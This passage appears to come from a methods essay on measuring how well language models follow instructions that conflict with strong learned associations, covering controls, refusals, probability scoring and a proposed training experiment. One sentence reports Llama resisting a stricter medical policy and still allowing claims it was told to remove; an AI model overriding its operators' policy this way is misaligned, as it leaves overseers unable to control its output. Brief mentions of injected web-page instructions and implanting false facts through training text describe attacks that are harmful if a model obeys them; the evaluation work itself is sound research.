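Comparing interference with P alone would make the model's control look better than it is. This was the main weakness of the neutral control condition in Wang's experiment.

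### Step 3: check the rule and the skill

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) describes a comprehension check for tasks with unusual rules. When a model had to do arithmetic in base 9, for example, the experimenters also asked it which whole number comes after a given one. A model that answers "9" when asked what comes after "8" has not understood the rule, because the correct answer in base 9 is "10".

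The check belongs in a separate conversation, and *MWE-ECL* tested whether this separation explains why models can find information but fail to use it. When a single prompt asked DeepSeek V4 Pro to find the relevant context and interpret the expression, it found the context every time but still misinterpreted four or five expressions in every set of 50. The benchmark also recorded 19 errors on "cold feet" in contexts where the feet were literally cold. In all 19, the model identified the literal context when asked to retrieve it but chose the figurative meaning, which it also preferred without any context. These errors are better evidence of weak control than a wrong answer alone.

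A model also has to be able to do the ordinary task. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* excludes questions that the model can't normally answer from its failure rate, and Hou and colleagues required models to score above chance on congruent flanker trials.

These exclusions create a new problem when models differ in size. Fouilhé and colleagues found that the smallest Pythia model they tested recalled 13% of the facts in their test and the largest 53%. The facts that the small model recalls are probably the most common ones, on which priors tend to be strong. Testing each model only on the facts it recalls could therefore give the small model a harder set of conflicts. It is better to also report results on the facts that all the models recall.

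### Step 4: vary the wording and the list length

Every model should receive the same set of wordings, and the results should include the average and the spread across wordings. Some wordings should put the request before the quote and others after it. If the ranking of two models changes with the wording, the evaluation hasn't shown that either has better control.

An experimenter can test whether control lasts by using lists of 1, 5 and 20 items. If accuracy falls in the longer lists, the experimenter can rerun them with the model's earlier answers replaced by correct ones. A large improvement on the later items would mean that the model's own mistakes had been prompting more. If accuracy stays low, a better explanation would be that the instruction loses influence as the list grows.

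### Step 5: record choices and probabilities

A model may fail a test because of how it has to answer. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, take this idea from developmental psychology, where a child may have an ability but fail a test of it because they misunderstand the question. Hu and Frank tested 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using a more demanding and a less demanding method for each task. For analogies and reasoning puzzles, they had the models either write an answer or choose between fixed options. For word prediction and grammar, they either asked the models a question about a text or read the relevant probabilities directly.

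The less demanding method generally gave better results, and its advantage was greater in smaller models for analogies, word prediction and grammar. On analogies and word prediction, the advantage also shrank as OLMo-7B trained on more text. So if an evaluation used only written answers, some of the improvement with size could come from handling the format better, which could easily be mistaken for better control.

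The reasoning puzzles, which come closest to testing whether a model can override a habit, showed no statistically significant change in the gap with size. In one puzzle, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. Larger models strongly preferred the tempting answers. Small models slightly preferred the correct answers, but gave far more probability to unusual answers that were neither correct nor tempting. Comparing only the correct and tempting answers therefore made small models look better at overriding the habit, when they mostly gave the tempting answers little probability to begin with.

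An evaluation should therefore record which of the two answers is more probable, their combined probability, and what the model writes. If "heavy" and "fonder" together have only 2% of the total probability, the margin between them is little help in predicting what the model will write.

Answers of more than one token need extra care because each added token usually lowers the total probability. Single-token answers avoid this problem. For longer answers, Wang summed the tokens' log-probabilities and also tried averaging them. Switching between the two methods reversed the direction of interference in one of 44 combinations of model and definition type.

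For written answers, a program that looks for the requested word is safer than a judging model. *Task Matters* (2025) warns that a judge's knowledge from training can bias its verdicts when the prompt conflicts with that knowledge. A judge with a strong prior for "fonder" might mark "heavy" wrong for the same reason the tested model would avoid it.

### Step 6: separate refusals from interference

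Cohen and Kincaid (2026), in *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*, deal with refusals by first estimating how often a model gives a valid answer. They then measure interference among the valid answers only:

interference = accuracy on congruent trials − accuracy on incongruent trials

One evaluation is adapted from the Implicit Association Test, which measures how strongly people associate one idea with another. The model sees a word and two pairs of categories, such as "male + career" and "female + family", and must choose the pair that contains the word's category. On incongruent trials, the pairs go against the stereotype. The analysis allows for some words being harder than others.

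The experiment had 960 trials, split equally among three models. The table gives interference in percentage points, with 95% intervals for the gender and career topic.

| Model | Gender and career | Gender and science |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.6 (2.6 to 17.3) | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.7 (0.2 to 4.9) | 0.2 |
| GPT-5 | 0.4 (−0.3 to 1.7) | 0.1 |

When Cohen and Kincaid shuffled the congruent and incongruent labels, the effects fell to near zero, as they should if the conflict caused them. But they used one wording and didn't measure the strength of each association separately, so Claude Sonnet 4 could have shown more interference either because its associations were stronger or because its control was weaker.

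More than 98% of answers were valid, so refusals could have had little effect on these results. They would matter if, for example, a model answered 95 of 100 congruent items correctly, but on 100 incongruent items gave the instructed answer 60 times, gave the habitual answer 20 times and refused 20 times.

If refusals count as failures, interference is 95 − 60 = 35 points. Among valid answers only, accuracy on incongruent items is 60 ÷ 80 = 75%, so interference is 20 points, and the 20% refusal rate is reported separately.

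The lower figure could still be wrong, because if the model refused mainly where the habit was strongest, the remaining items would be too easy. Counting all the refusals as failures and then as successes gives a range of 15 to 35 points. Evaluators should report such a range whenever refusals are common.

### Two models with the same accuracy

The next table applies these measurements to two invented models, A and B. Each model gets 100 items in four groups of 25, and the neutral openings favour neither answer. Both models have the same neutral and incongruent margins in each group.

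| Group | Prior strength in A | Prior strength in B | Neutral margin | Incongruent margin | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 15 | 6 | 5 | −1 | 6 |
| 4 | 20 | 8 | 5 | −3 | 8 |

Both models obey on groups 1 and 2 and fail on groups 3 and 4, so each has 50% accuracy. Their average interference is also the same, at 5 units. Even an evaluation with neutral controls would score them equally if it didn't measure the priors.

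In A, interference rises by 2 units for every 5 units of prior strength, so w = 0.4. In B, it rises by 2 for every 2, so w = 1. The instruction removes 60% of the prior's influence in A and none in B, so only B has weak control. If B had priors as strong as A's, its margin would be zero in group 1 and negative in the other three.

Another useful measure is how strong a prior has to be before the model stops obeying. The margin is zero when P = I ÷ w, which is 12.5 for A and 5 for B. An experimenter can estimate this threshold from the model's choices across items of different prior strength, without subtracting one noisy score from another. But the threshold depends on I as well as w, so a misunderstood instruction could also lower it. The neutral margin would show this, because it would be low too.

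Errors in measuring the prior can hide the difference between A and B. Random error multiplies the slope by the reliability of the measured prior. If that reliability were 0.4 for B, B's true slope of 1 would appear to be 0.4, the same as A's true slope. This is the main reason to measure the prior with several wordings.

Real models won't fit the formula neatly. Much of the interference in Wang's results didn't depend on the measured prior, so an analysis should allow for a constant amount of interference as well as a part that varies with the prior.

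### A proposal: train a habit in measured doses

Famous sayings differ from obscure ones in rhythm, length and much else, so comparing them can't prove that the prior causes the interference. MacLeod and Dunbar avoided this problem by teaching people new names for shapes and testing them after different amounts of practice. The experiment proposed here would do the same with a language model.

The closest evidence comes from LMEnt, which counted how often a subject and an answer appeared together in the training text. It tested checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model with prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is". Early in training, the model gave the false answer in 58% to 78% of cases. After about one pass through the data, facts that had appeared in 100 or more training steps became much harder to override. Rarer facts stayed easier to override, though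 their rate of false answers fell, partly recovered and fell again.

This looks like an effect of how often the model saw each fact in training, but common facts differ from rare ones in other ways. The prompts also contained false statements rather than instructions. A controlled experiment would need invented material, like that in *LECAT* (2026), which trained a small model on children's stories mixed with sentences about invented groups called "valins" and "pezzdens".

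For the proposed experiment, one could take several copies of an instruction-tuned model and train each on a different number of sentences that call valins red, from none to several thousand. After training, each copy would get four tests:

- Complete "The valin was" without an instruction, which measures the prior for "red" over "blue".
- Complete the same sentence when the prompt asks for "blue".
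- Follow the same request with an invented word that never appeared in training, as a neutral control.
- Read about one blue valin, then give either its colour or the colour valins usually have.

The last test copies the reversal that MacLeod and Dunbar found. After a small dose, the blue valin in the prompt should make it harder to recall the usual colour, but after a large dose, the usual colour should make it harder to report that this valin is blue.

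The same dose can produce priors of different strengths in different models. *FictionalQA* (2025) notes that larger models can memorise text after fewer repetitions, so a comparison between sizes should match models on the measured prior, even if this requires different doses. The training text should state the association plainly and consistently. According to *Believe It or Not* (2025), plainness and consistency matter more than realism in documents used to implant a false fact.

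The effect of a dose also depends on its timing and on the other training data. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) reports that strings planted four times each in Qwen3-14B's training data had a median memorisation score of 1.07 when every planted string had that dose, but 13.29 when others had higher doses. The cause is unclear because the first run contained only 128 planted examples and the second contained 2,720. Strings placed late in training also left a stronger trace. Each copy of the model should therefore be trained with a single dose level, with the repetitions spread evenly through a run of the same length.

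Training could also spoil the neutral control. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained models on a passage linking joy with the colour vermilion. Afterwards, the models also used "vermilion" for sand, polluted water and human skin. In one model, such spillover appeared after only three presentations of a text.

If "red" became more likely after every invented word, the neutral items would no longer be neutral, and the experimenter would need to measure their baseline again after each dose. Using colours that were already fairly likely before training should also help, because Sun and colleagues found little spillover when the key word's probability before training was above 0.001.

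Another set of copies could practise following contrary instructions on *other* words while learning about valins. If practice improves control, these copies should obey contrary instructions about valins more often than other copies with the same measured prior. If it only teaches narrow habits, the improvement should be limited to the practised words.

### Confounds that remain

Published test items may appear in a model's training data. Hu and Frank argue that this is a minor problem in their study, because they compare two ways of testing the same items and have no strong reason to expect contamination to favour one. The argument doesn't work for sayings with new endings, because a model that has seen the Prize items may have learned "heavy" as an answer, which would help on incongruent items but not on neutral ones. If a model does much better on the published items than on fresh ones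 with similar prior strength, it may have memorised them.

An ambiguous instruction can make a reasonable answer look like a failure. People should therefore try the items first, as crowd workers did for the Inverse Scaling Prize. The scoring should also close loopholes, such as when "fonder" could begin a longer quote that still follows the instruction.

Very high and very low scores hide differences. GPT-5's interference of 0.4 points could mean that it has excellent control or that the associations were too weak to challenge it. Measuring probabilities helps, as does testing a wide range of prior strengths, which makes each model more likely to obey on some items and fail on others.

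### When an instruction should lose

Evaluators have to specify which answer is desirable before they count obedience as success. A model should not follow an instruction that would cause serious harm, such as one to misstate a medicine dose to a patient. Nor should it follow an instruction from a source without the authority to give it, such as text on a web page saying to ignore the user. Fouilhé and colleagues make a similar point about facts. New information in a prompt should usually replace outdated knowledge, but a model should resist false information that an attacker has inserted.

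*Rewired or Gated?* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models from three families were more likely than their base versions to reject a short false claim and answer from memory. The difference nearly vanished when a coherent passage presented the claim. The paper presents rejection as the right response to an unsupported falsehood. But if the user asks for the answer *according to the passage*, the model should give the passage's answer even if it is false.

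Resistance to an instruction can also make a model more permissive than instructed. In the experiment by Barreto and colleagues, Llama resisted the stricter medical policy most and kept allowing claims that the policy required it to remove.

The test should include items for which the prior gives the correct answer. For example, the prompt could mention a friend who thinks the saying ends in "heavy" and then ask how it really ends. A model that always repeated the prompt's word would pass every item that told it to change the ending but fail these, while a model that always recited the saying would do the opposite.
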